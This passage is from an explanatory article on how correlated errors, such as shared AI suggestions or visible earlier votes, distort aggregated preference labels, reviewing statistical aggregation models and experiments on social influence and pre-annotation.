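The formula also fails if a rater's skill is zero, because it then requires division by zero. With only three raters, the agreement rates can't be used to test whether the raters are independent, because some set of accuracies fits almost any three plausible rates perfectly.

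### How a shared suggestion misleads the model

In the earlier example of five raters with a shared suggestion, any two raters agree on 68.5% of pairs, so each c is 0.37. The formula gives a skill of 0.61 and an accuracy of 80%, but the true accuracy is 70%.

Adding more raters does not reveal the mistake. Every pair of raters agrees equally often, as they would if all the raters were independent and equally accurate. The full voting patterns differ only slightly from what independence predicts. The five raters are unanimous on 34.7% of comparisons, while independent raters with 80% accuracy would be unanimous on 33.7%. A maximum-likelihood fit to the full voting patterns, assuming balanced classes and equally accurate raters, still gives an accuracy of 80%.

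When raters are equally reliable, the inferred "truth" is the majority verdict. It matches the suggestion on 91% of pairs but the better answer on only 75%. The model is also far too confident.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Model's probability that the majority is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 34.7% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 to 1 | 38.4% | 98.6% | 75.2% |
| 3 to 2 | 26.9% | 80.4% | 56.1% |

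The model may also underrate the most useful rater. Suppose one of the five never looks at the suggestion but is also right 70% of the time. This rater agrees with each follower on only 58% of pairs, while the followers still agree with one another on 68.5%. The formula gives the four followers an accuracy of 80% and the independent rater 63%, so each follower's vote counts about 2.6 times as much as the independent rater's. A manager who dropped the rater with the lowest estimated accuracy would lose the only one whose errors are unrelated to the suggestion.

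The Dawid–Skene model can do worse than majority voting when the raters are language models. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined ratings from 11 to 20 language models on several public datasets. On two preference datasets, PKU-BETTER and PKU-SAFER, majority voting matched the reference label about 70% of the time, compared with 55% for Dawid–Skene. On a summarization dataset, Dawid–Skene did better, with 71% against 60% for majority voting. Correlated errors are a plausible reason for Dawid–Skene's failures, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes the Dawid–Skene estimator as sensitive to wrong modeling assumptions and majority voting as robust to them.

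### Models that allow for dependence

One way to detect dependence between workers is to look for copied mistakes. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (Jiang, Niu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which five workers report where five researchers are employed. Two workers copy from a third, so the three outvote the only fully correct worker on three of the five researchers. For each pair of workers, the paper's method compares how likely their answers would be with and without copying. It then gives copied answers less weight, estimates the truth again and repeats.

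Shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two raters are each right 70% of the time, and a question has ten equally likely wrong answers. By Jiang and colleagues' formulas, independent raters give the same wrong answer 0.9% of the time. If one copies half of the other's answers, this rises to 15.5%, or 17 times as often. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so the figures are 9% and 19.5%, and each shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying. The method also relies on an initial majority vote to identify mistakes. If copied answers decide the vote, any errors among them initially count as correct.

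Other methods sort raters into groups, such as annotators who had the same training. In a model by Ibrahim and colleagues, each group has a hidden collective opinion. Members err independently around their group's opinion, and the groups err independently around the truth. An algorithm finds the groups from the correlations between raters, infers each group's opinion, and then combines the opinions. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this beat methods that ignore groups. But the same identifiability problem applies to groups, because estimating their accuracy requires at least three independent ones. If every rater sees the same suggestion, there may be only one group, and its opinion cannot be distinguished from the truth.

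*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) also groups raters by agreement, to find people who sabotage a task together. The agreement rates can separate honest raters from saboteurs but do not show which group is which, so the analyst must either trust one particular rater or assume that most raters are honest. The same limit would apply to sincere annotators who misread a guideline. If they were the majority, the method could accept them as the reliable group.

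Snorkel, a system from Stanford researchers, combines labels from small programs, such as keyword rules, that may rely on the same evidence. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach et al., 2017) presents a method for estimating which of these sources depend on each other. The method predicts each source's vote from the other votes, treating the true answer as unknown, and uses a penalty to remove weak dependencies. On existing information extraction tasks, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.5 points. The number of possible dependencies grows with the square of the number of sources, so the method works best when few exist, but a suggestion that reaches every rater creates dependencies among all of them.

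Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapt a model from physics to AI raters. Each rater has a tendency to vote yes or no, and each pair of raters has a coupling, a number that describes how much more or less likely they are to vote yes together. In one example, raters 1 and 3 share training data and usually agree, while rater 2 tends to differ from both. The votes are no, yes, yes. Using each rater's actual error rates but assuming independence gives a 96.8% probability that the true answer is yes. The correct probability is 3.8%, because this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no as when it is yes.

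Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. In the first Ising column below, the couplings can differ depending on which of the two answers is true, while in the second they are the same for both.

| Task | Ising, different couplings | Ising, same couplings | Weighted vote | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the passage relevant? | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
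| Is the comment toxic? | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Is the summary correct? | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

These gains require estimating more parameters. With four raters, the more flexible Ising model has 21 unknown parameters, but the label patterns provide only 15 numbers to estimate them from. Six raters provide 63 numbers for 43 unknowns, but estimation requires many items that all six have labeled. Balasubramanian and colleagues also use approximate versions of EM and warn of overfitting. They prove that methods that assume raters are independent can keep making errors even with unlimited raters, while the best possible rule makes almost none. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the true parameters.

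The results may not carry over fully to preference pairs. "Toxic" and "not toxic" are different kinds of label, so the pattern of agreement between raters can be a clue to the true one. If an interface randomly decides which response appears on the left, "left better" and "right better" are symmetric, and the couplings should be the same for both. The Ising verdict then reduces to a weighted vote. If the raters are also interchangeable, as in the shared-suggestion example, it reduces to a simple majority, and the model can lower the stated confidence but cannot improve the verdict.

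Zhao and colleagues instead look for hidden influences shared by many AI raters. Their method, CARE, treats ratings as depending on true quality and on confounders, such as a shared taste for long answers. It first separates direct links between individual raters from panel-wide patterns. It then divides those patterns into factors, labels one of them "quality" and weights the raters accordingly. One variant uses only relations between pairs of raters, while the other sorts raters into three roughly independent groups and uses the groups' joint patterns.

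On all six datasets with numerical scores, CARE had the lowest error of the methods Zhao and colleagues compared. Its largest error reduction relative to majority voting was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback. On classification and preference data, one of its two variants was best on five of six datasets. On PKU-BETTER, the three-group variant reached 78%, compared with 70% for majority voting. The choice of variant can matter more than the choice between CARE and majority voting. On the preference dataset SHP, the three-group variant reached 70% and the other variant 54%, compared with 63% for majority voting. A developer without reference labels would not know which variant to use.

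CARE's most important assumption is its rule for choosing which factor represents quality. By default, the variant based on two-rater relations assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality. In the shared-suggestion example, each rater matches the suggestion on 79% of pairs and the better answer on only 70%, so the suggestion is the strongest influence. Because all five raters respond equally to the suggestion, the relations between them contain only one shared factor, which mixes suggestion and truth. Zhao and colleagues recommend using a small set of human-rated examples when quality may not be the strongest factor.

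### Why labels alone cannot reveal every shared error

No cleverer algorithm can remove this difficulty. Consider two situations in which the left and right answers are equally likely to be better:

- In the first, raters err independently and are right 80% of the time.
- In the second, raters judge by how confident each answer sounds. The more confident answer is the better one on 83.3% of pairs. Each rater picks it 80% of the time, with independent slips. Raters are therefore right on 0.833 × 0.8 + 0.167 × 0.2 = 70% of pairs.

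In both situations, each label independently has an 80% probability of matching a hidden left-or-right value. That value marks the better answer in the first situation and the more confident answer in the second. Any given pattern of labels is therefore equally likely in both situations, for any number of raters and pairs. An algorithm that uses only the labels must return the same estimates in both, and they will be wrong in at least one.

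Dependence-aware methods get around this by assuming, for example, that the error affects only some raters, that most raters are honest, or that quality has the strongest influence on the labels. These assumptions can be sensible, but they are hard to check from the labels that the method is meant to correct.

Trusted expert labels for 100 randomly chosen pairs would usually distinguish the two situations, because the majority of five raters would be right on 94% of pairs in the first and 79% in the second. Ibrahim and colleagues report that even a few known answers can improve estimates of raters' error rates.

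An analyst who knows that raters share an error cannot always repair the labels. In the shared-suggestion example, the majority is more likely right than wrong however the votes split, so no rule that uses only the five labels can beat its accuracy of 75.2%. If the analyst also knew the suggestion on each pair and how often raters followed it, the best rule would reach 75.6%, well below the 83.7% that the same raters reach without a suggestion.

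### Rating the raters in pairwise comparisons

The Dawid–Skene model treats each pair as a separate question with its own answer, but comparisons are often related. For example, if response A beats B and B beats C, a rater who prefers C to A is more likely to be mistaken.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, use this structure in a model called Crowd-BT. It combines the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability ηₖ for each rater k. If answers i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that rater k prefers i is:

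P(k prefers i to j) = ηₖ × σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ) × σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)

A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference. If answer i's score is two points higher, a fully reliable rater prefers it 88% of the time, and a rater with η = 0.8 prefers it 73% of the time. The algorithm estimates scores and reliabilities together. It can also choose which pair to send to which rater next, based on the expected information gain about both.

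Crowd-BT handles difficulty better than the basic Dawid–Skene model, because it treats every rater as about equally likely to choose either answer when the two have nearly equal scores. It can also compare raters who never labeled the same pair, if other comparisons connect the answers they judged. Language model datasets often lack such connections, since many answers appear in only one pair. A reward model that predicts scores from the text can compensate for this, much as Khetan and colleagues' classifier does for items with only one label.

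Crowd-BT still assumes independence, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the labels, given the scores and reliabilities. If every annotator favors longer answers, those answers get higher scores and the annotators all look reliable. Crowd-BT can identify a rater who departs from the common ranking, but that ranking may contain the shared error. The old ambiguity of direction also returns, because reversing the sign of every score and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probability of the data unchanged.

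### Whether preferences have a true answer

All of these models infer a hidden true answer, but critics object that preferences may not have one. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that an objective truth does not always exist, for instance when people evaluate art or sentiment. A person who prefers a brief response to a detailed one has not made a mistake, even if most others disagree.

The Dawid–Skene model can treat a minority preference as error. Suppose that most raters like brief answers and a minority consistently likes detailed ones. On pairs that differ mainly in length, the model may estimate that a minority rater is right only 30% of the time. It then gives that rater's vote a negative weight, so a vote for the detailed answer counts as evidence for the brief one. This weight becomes more negative as the minority votes more consistently.

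One reply comes from cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists who ask questions about a culture without knowing the accepted answers. The latent truth in this theory is the answer that members of the culture share, which need not be a fact about the outside world. For true-or-false questions, the theory estimates each person's cultural knowledge from their agreement with others, using essentially the same equation as c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂. It also tests whether a single pattern dominates the agreement, as it should if everyone shares one culture. Anders and Batchelder later extended the theory to several groups, each with its own answers.

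This gives "the preference of a defined population" a clear meaning, and it lets an analyst check whether one population is enough. But consensus among annotators can come from the labeling process rather than their culture. The five raters who were shown the same suggestion would easily pass the test for a single culture, because one pattern explains all their agreement, even though that agreement would come largely from the interface.

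Researchers who study human label variation instead propose that developers stop looking for one answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation or opinion, and that developers should preserve it. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. It performed as well as or better than models trained on majority labels, and its uncertainty better matched the actual disagreement among annotators.

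Different kinds of answer pairs probably need different treatment. If one answer contains a false date, a minority of raters who miss the error are wrong. If the answers differ only in tone, a model that infers one true answer discards part of what the developer wanted to learn. Many real pairs differ in both accuracy and tone, as when the more pleasant answer is less accurate.

Annotators still need to be independent when a model doesn't assume a single true answer. Suppose that 60% of users prefer the shorter of two answers, and that annotators are a random sample of those users. An AI suggests one of the answers, and each annotator follows the suggestion half the time and their own preference otherwise. If the suggestion favors the shorter answer, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% will choose the shorter answer. If it favors the longer one, only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% will. Keeping every individual label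 would preserve the 80% or 30% rather than recover the users' 60%.

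## Experiments in which people see earlier ratings

A model of influence needs an estimate of how often raters follow the ratings they see, which experiments can provide by altering early ratings at random. The alterations carry no information about quality, so any effect on later ratings must come from people seeing them. Ordinary rating data cannot provide this estimate, because an item may get good ratings both early and late simply because it is good.

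### A fake first vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, each of which started with an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote or neither.

The next person to view a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the next viewer of a comment without one. This increase is relative, so if 10% of viewers would normally have voted a comment up, 13.2% did with the artificial vote. The effect accumulated as later viewers saw the extra votes, and the final ratings of comments given an artificial up-vote were 25% higher on average.

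Artificial down-votes had no such lasting effect. Some viewers followed them, but others responded with up-votes, and the two reactions canceled out in the final scores. Aral told MIT News that people are more skeptical of negative influence and more likely to correct it. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, suggested that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive. Muchnik and colleagues report a tendency to up-vote, which fits his suggestion. Under either explanation, the asymmetry is hard to apply to preference pairs, because a vote for one answer is also a vote against the other.

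Herding appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, information technology, general news or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether subjectivity or emotional content might explain the difference. Subjectivity alone seems a poor explanation, because the "fun" stories showed no herding.

Voting was voluntary, so an artificial up-vote could have attracted voters who were more generous without changing anyone's mind. Taylor says in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the artificial votes drew more people into voting, but that the team found little evidence that they drew a different type of person. The share of up-votes changed within subgroups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Only that part matters for annotation, because paid annotators label whatever they receive.

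### Films with swapped likes

A second field experiment found that ratings recovered from manipulation. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016) worked with a telecommunications company that rented films through its television service for $1.30 to $5.20. The company added a menu of 15 popular films, ordered by their number of recent likes. In some weeks it showed the true order, and in others it swapped the positions and like counts of randomly chosen films, including some from outside the menu. The experiment ran for 24 weeks, and 22,043 subscribers rented films from the menu.

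Moving a film up one place in the false rankings raised its weekly rentals by about 4%. But a promoted film received 33.1% fewer likes than a film that had earned the same place, and a demoted film received 30.1% more. If the company had kept reordering the menu by likes, films would have tended to return to the places they had earned. Rentals of the swapped films returned to their expected level in about four weeks.

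Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest that outside information explains the difference. Many subscribers already knew something about the films, whereas readers of a new comment have little other information. In support, they found the effect of a change in rank was 84% smaller for the quarter of films with the most votes on IMDb, a film website. They also cite an earlier experiment with songs by unknown bands, in which popularity reinforced itself for all but the very best and worst songs. Money alone does not seem to explain the result, because subscribers relied more on the rankings when films were expensive.

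Godinho de Matos and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is tentative, since the two settings also differed in their interfaces and products. The company undid the swaps after each week of false counts, so the experiment could not measure the effects of a lasting manipulation. Each swap changed a film's position as well as its like count, so the results mix social influence with the convenience of appearing first.

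The recovery also doesn't mean that individual ratings were free of influence. The promoted film was compared with a better film that belonged in that place, so it could have received more likes than it deserved and still have fallen short. Such an error may be tolerable in a ranking that updates every week, but a preference label usually enters the training data once, with no later round to correct it.

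### Estimates that converge

Other experiments ask people for a number, show them other people's numbers and let them revise. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students answer factual questions about subjects such as geography and crime. Each student estimated each answer five times. There were three conditions, in which students saw nothing between rounds, their group's average estimate or everyone's individual estimates. Students who saw other estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but their group's collective error did not fall.

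For example, suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 95, 110 and 125. Their average is 110, which is off by 10. They learn the average, and each moves halfway toward it, to 102.5, 110 and 117.5. The average is still 110. The average individual error has fallen from 13.3 to 10, so people have some reason to feel they have learned something. But the guesses now span a range half as wide, which no longer includes the true value.

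Individual improvement is weak evidence that a group has improved. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8. Convergence toward the group's average can produce such a gain even if the average never moves. When most people start with the same bias, convergence can do harm because, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out, estimates then cluster more tightly around the wrong value.

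Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that social influence can also make a group's average estimate more accurate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, they placed 1,360 people in online groups of 40. Each person gave an estimate and revised it twice. In decentralized networks, everyone saw the estimates of the same number of neighbors, and the group averages became more accurate. In centralized networks, everyone saw one central person's estimate, and the accuracy of the average depended heavily on whether that person pulled the group toward or away from the truth.

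The improvement arose because accurate people tended to revise less. In the example, if the person who guessed 95 keeps that guess and the other two revise as before, the average falls to 107.5 and the group's error shrinks from 10 to 7.5. If the person who guessed 125 keeps that guess instead, the average rises to 112.5.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalyzes four experiments with 2,885 participants to try to reconcile these conflicting findings. It concludes that the effect of social influence depends on how concentrated the influence is and how the initial estimates are distributed. A general rule that discussion helps or hurts will therefore be wrong for some groups.

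In these estimation experiments, everyone recorded an independent estimate before seeing anyone else's, so the researchers could still use the first estimates if the revisions turned out worse. Many annotation processes lack this safeguard. A reviewer who sees a colleague's label as soon as they open a task never makes an independent judgment.

### Crowd workers who see earlier votes

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested how visible votes affect paid workers' labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a document and decided whether it was relevant to a topic. The documents were web pages, news articles and medical papers, and Eickhoff compared the workers' answers with expert labels from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Workers who saw no earlier votes matched the experts about 80% of the time.

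In one experiment, the interface showed workers invented votes from ten previous workers, with anywhere from zero to ten calling the document relevant. The more "relevant" votes workers saw, the more likely they were to choose "relevant", regardless of what the experts had said. Even or nearly even splits, with four to six "relevant" votes, had little effect. Unlike the news site's users, workers also followed negative votes, though somewhat less strongly than positive ones.

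Eickhoff then showed workers the real votes of earlier workers. These votes were informative, since most earlier workers were right, yet accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. Further analysis suggested that workers were following early mistakes. Agreement with the existing majority also rose sharply as votes accumulated, but only gently when the interface hid them.

A larger comparison used 4,500 topic-document pairs, with three workers per pair in each condition. Visible votes reduced accuracy from 79% to 69% overall. The loss ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across nine sets of topics and was statistically significant in six. Eickhoff does not explain this variation, but information cascades could produce it.

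Eickhoff also trained search engines on the labels, which is the closest these experiments come to training a reward model. The scores in the table measure how well each system ranked documents by the experts' standards, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The last column gives the scores for a standard keyword formula that needs no training labels.

| Documents | Neural ranker, votes hidden | Neural ranker, votes visible | Keyword formula |
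|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Medical papers | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| News articles | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The neural ranker matched or beat the formula on all three collections with independent labels, but did worse than the formula on all three with labels from workers who saw earlier votes. A second type of ranker, based on decision trees, dropped by less, between 0.01 and 0.04. The experiment cannot separate any effect of shared errors from the effect of less accurate labels, because it did not include equally inaccurate labels with independent mistakes.

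The workers could read the documents throughout, which complicates the explanation that Godinho de Matos and colleagues offer for the film experiment. Access to other information may not protect people from herding if using it takes effort. Reading a long medical paper takes more effort than recalling a famous film, and workers in the larger comparison earned three cents per label.

Researchers may often overlook such effects. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* reviewed crowdsourcing research presented at a human computation conference from 2018 to 2020 and concluded that cognitive biases may often affect crowd workers, but that researchers typically do not consider them as a source of poor data.

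### Checkers who see the first answer

Statistical agencies encountered this problem decades before anyone trained a reward model. Their clerks turn written answers, such as a description of someone's job, into numerical codes, and other clerks check the results. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) distinguishes two methods of checking. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's answer and accepts or changes it. In independent verification, one or more other coders work without seeing that answer, and a rule such as a majority vote determines the final code.

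Dependent checkers miss many errors. In a sample from the 1965 Swedish census, they reduced errors in an easy item, a person's relationship to the head of the household, from 19 to 9. Errors in coding a person's industry, a harder task, fell only from 80 to 53. Lyberg notes that the comparison may exaggerate the checkers' failures, because the "correct" code was the majority choice of three skilled coders who sometimes disagreed. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that checkers miss half of all errors.

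*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) compared checking methods on 8,973 American death certificates. Experts who had not seen the original codes identified 1,180 errors. Checkers who had seen the codes missed 369 of those errors, or 31%. Harris and French cite earlier studies in which checkers who saw the original codes missed 30% to 70% of errors, depending on the difficulty of the coding.

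The checkers also marked 357 correct codes as errors. These false alarms almost exactly offset the missed errors, so the checkers reported an error rate of 4.24%, against a true rate of 4.27%. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would have thought the checking was nearly perfect.

Even 31% may be optimistic for routine work. The checkers were ten of the unit's best coders, knew that others would examine their work and had no production targets. The year before, dependent checkers had earned bonuses for volume and had to retype a record only if they changed it, which made agreement the quickest option. When the agency replaced dependent with independent verification, the measured error rate rose from 2.5% to 3.2%. The staff and instructions were almost the same, so the increase probably came from errors that dependent checkers had missed.

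To isolate the effect of seeing earlier answers, Harris and French also had six experts each code five batches blind and five with access to two other coders' codes, assigning the batches at random. After the experts' own mistakes were removed, the original error rate came out at 4.27% when they worked blind and 3.60% when they could see the other codes. Seeing earlier codes led the same people to find about 16% fewer errors. That is smaller than the 31% that the ordinary checkers missed, which suggests that expertise reduces the influence of earlier answers without eliminating it.

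The study also shows how seeing other coders' work can make people look more accurate than they are. When two experts disagreed, Harris and French decided who was right partly by comparing them with four other coders. By this test, the sighted experts had an error rate of 0.56% and the blind experts 1.26%. But the sighted experts had seen the work of two of those four coders, and Harris and French call the test "unquestionably biased" in the sighted experts' favor.

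Independent verification also has weaknesses. When the three original coders split two to one, a blind expert agreed with the majority's code in only about 80% of cases. Two careless coders who overlook the same instruction can outvote a careful one. Lyberg adds that the method costs more and takes longer, although Statistics Sweden had largely adopted it by 1986.

If an agency uses dependent checkers, Lyberg suggests that its best coders should do the original work and the weaker ones the checking. Suppose one group makes errors on 10% of items and the other on 20%, and checkers catch half of all errors. Then 5% of items remain wrong if the better group does the original coding, compared with 10% if it does the checking. This assumes that both groups are equally good at catching errors. Lyberg says that the catch rate was fairly stable in the Swedish studies, but that managers resisted assigning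 their best coders to the original work.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), survey researchers Beck, Eckman and colleagues later proposed four psychological reasons why checkers miss errors: they try to save effort, rely on mental shortcuts, defer to sources they like or trust, and assume that an existing answer must have some logic behind it. None of these reasons is specific to coding occupations or causes of death.

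### How far the results apply to preference labels

None of these experiments had annotators choose between two language model answers after seeing someone else's choice. The closest is *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018), in which people picked the best answer from a list. Participants strongly favored answers near the top, and perceived popularity strengthened this bias. Popularity, attention and the number of answers each had a weak effect, but together they could stop people's choices from reflecting the quality of the answers. The task resembles preference labeling, but an annotator comparing two answers has much less to read.

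Preference annotators who see earlier judgments would probably move toward them, as people did when they voted on comments, labeled documents and checked codes, whether or not they were paid. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 32% figure from the news site comes from volunteers who could ignore a comment, and Eickhoff's workers usually saw a tally of votes, which may be more persuasive than a single label. Statistical coders' work is more like reviewing an annotator's labels, because they see one earlier answer and have written rules to apply.

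The influence of an earlier label should also depend on the type of pair. A reviewer who checks an answer for a false date is doing something like a coder's job, and can look the date up. If two answers differ mainly in tone, the reviewer can't look up which is better, and the earlier label may be the most definite evidence available. The higher miss rates for difficult codes and the weak effect on famous films both suggest that reviewers would defer most on close calls, which are also the pairs where a developer has the most to gain from a second opinion.

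Preference review may be worse than statistical coding in some respects. Suppose an annotator and a reviewer are both right 70% of the time, and the reviewer has the final say. A reviewer who judges independently overturns 70% of wrong labels but also 30% of right ones. A reviewer who accepts the first label without thinking half the time overturns 35% of wrong labels and 15% of right ones. In both cases the final label is right 70% of the time, so review does not improve accuracy.

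The difference appears when the developer sends disagreements to a third annotator, as the American and Swedish censuses of 1970 did for some of their coding. If the first two annotators work alone, they disagree on 42% of pairs. A third annotator, also right 70% of the time, settles these, and final accuracy is 78.4%, the same as a majority vote of three such annotators working independently. If the second annotator sees and often accepts the first label, only 21% of pairs reach the third annotator, but final accuracy falls to 74.2%.

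## Experiments in which annotators see AI suggestions

An AI suggestion, or pre-annotation, works much like an earlier rating, but a developer can have one model suggest a label for every item in a dataset. The model's mistakes then reach every annotator, whereas a careless colleague's mistakes affect only the items that colleague labeled.

Five experiments have measured how far annotators follow AI suggestions. In two, people assigned themes to interviews or conversations, a task on which competent readers can disagree. In the other three, people checked emissions figures, verified facts or answered test questions, and the researchers had reference answers. None of the experiments asked annotators to choose between two answers to the same prompt, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

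### Early studies of pre-annotation

Annotators were correcting automatic suggestions, a practice called pre-annotation, long before chatbots existed. In a review of this work, Beck and colleagues credit Fort and Sagot (2010), who studied part-of-speech labeling, with observing that errors tend to be random when people label text unaided but more systematic when they correct a program's output. Beck and colleagues also warn that studies reporting good results from pre-annotation, such as those by Lingren and colleagues on clinical text, often measured quality by inter-rater agreement, which can be inflated when annotators see the same suggestions.

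*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's suggestions on four policy experts, who read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and labeled each paragraph by topic. Each expert labeled one transcript unaided and another on which GPT-4 had already marked topics. Every transcript was labeled both ways.

Experts who saw GPT-4's topics chose 71.4% of them, compared with 44.0% for experts who worked unaided. Those who saw the topics also worked more than twice as fast, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. The effect varied between transcripts: the share of GPT-4's topics chosen rose from 31.4% to 84.9% on one, but only from 68.4% to 71.1% on another. With four experts and four transcripts, differences between individuals could explain some of this.

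The suggestions also affected which topics the experts thought of. In an earlier stage, two experts drew up a list of topics while looking at GPT-4's list of 22, and two worked without it. The first two mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and ended with 12, while the other two ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely.

### Themes with no single correct answer

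Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger experiment on a similar task. They recruited 410 annotators through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. In the main experiment, the annotators read 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about vaccination and community resources during the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal" as a reason for vaccination. Five people labeled each quote in each of four conditions:

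- In the control condition, annotators saw no suggestions.
- In the second condition, the words "Suggested tags:" and a list of GPT-4's labels followed the quote.
- The third condition was the same, except that the text said the tags came from AI.
- In the fourth condition, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's labels among the options.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

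| Votes needed to accept a label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimity was most common when the interface highlighted the labels in advance. Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew that an AI had produced them. Suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had a smaller but still large effect. Of the labels it suggested, 65% became the majority label.

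Agreement rises in this design because all five annotators see the same list. Suppose a label is borderline, so each annotator working alone would apply it with probability 50%. A majority of the five would then apply it half the time, and all five would apply it 3% of the time. If GPT-4 suggests the label, and each annotator accepts the suggestion half the time and otherwise judges alone, each applies the label with probability 75%. A majority then applies it 90% of the time, and all five do so 24% of the time. Any two annotators agree 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, even if the suggestion contains no information about the quote.

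The majority rule magnifies the effect. In this example, the suggestion raises each annotator's chance of applying the label by 25 percentage points, and the chance that the majority applies it by 40. A majority vote of five would normally protect against one person's mistake, but here it gives the AI more influence over the final label. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that high agreement among assisted annotators is a good sign only if the researcher has reason to think the AI's judgment is better than the annotators'.

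Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer might with a test set. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were identical in both cases. Llama's score was 0.44 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions.

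The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. The majority of annotators working without suggestions found people "basing decisions on data" in only four of the 200 quotes, making it the least common personal reason for vaccination. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority found it in 19 quotes, making it tied for second most common.

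Giving each annotator suggestions from a different model might not have solved the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the F1 score was 0.62, well above either model's score against labels from unaided people. The two models apparently applied the codebook in some shared way that people did not, so suggestions from both would still have pushed annotators in the same direction.

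The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. The task has no answer key, and suggestions may remind annotators of labels they would otherwise overlook in a long list. Assisted annotators said they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators, so their greater confidence may not reflect greater skill. The checks were too few and too easy to detect a subtle difference in either direction.

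The suggestions saved no time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. The experts in Choi and colleagues' study did save time, perhaps because they were searching long transcripts for relevant passages that GPT-4 had already marked.

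### Planted errors in emissions figures

When a task has a correct answer, researchers can plant errors in the suggestions and count how many people catch them. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 US crowd workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen stated a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had written all the suggestions themselves to control the type and position of the errors.

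Everyone checked the same ten tables. Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task independently, which produced 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups:

- Participants who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants either could or could not earn a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%.

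Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, where every participant saw four wrong suggestions. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors in which the suggestion came from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of suggestions that broke the definitions in the instructions, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. Each type of error appeared in only a few tables, so some of the difference may come from the tables themselves.

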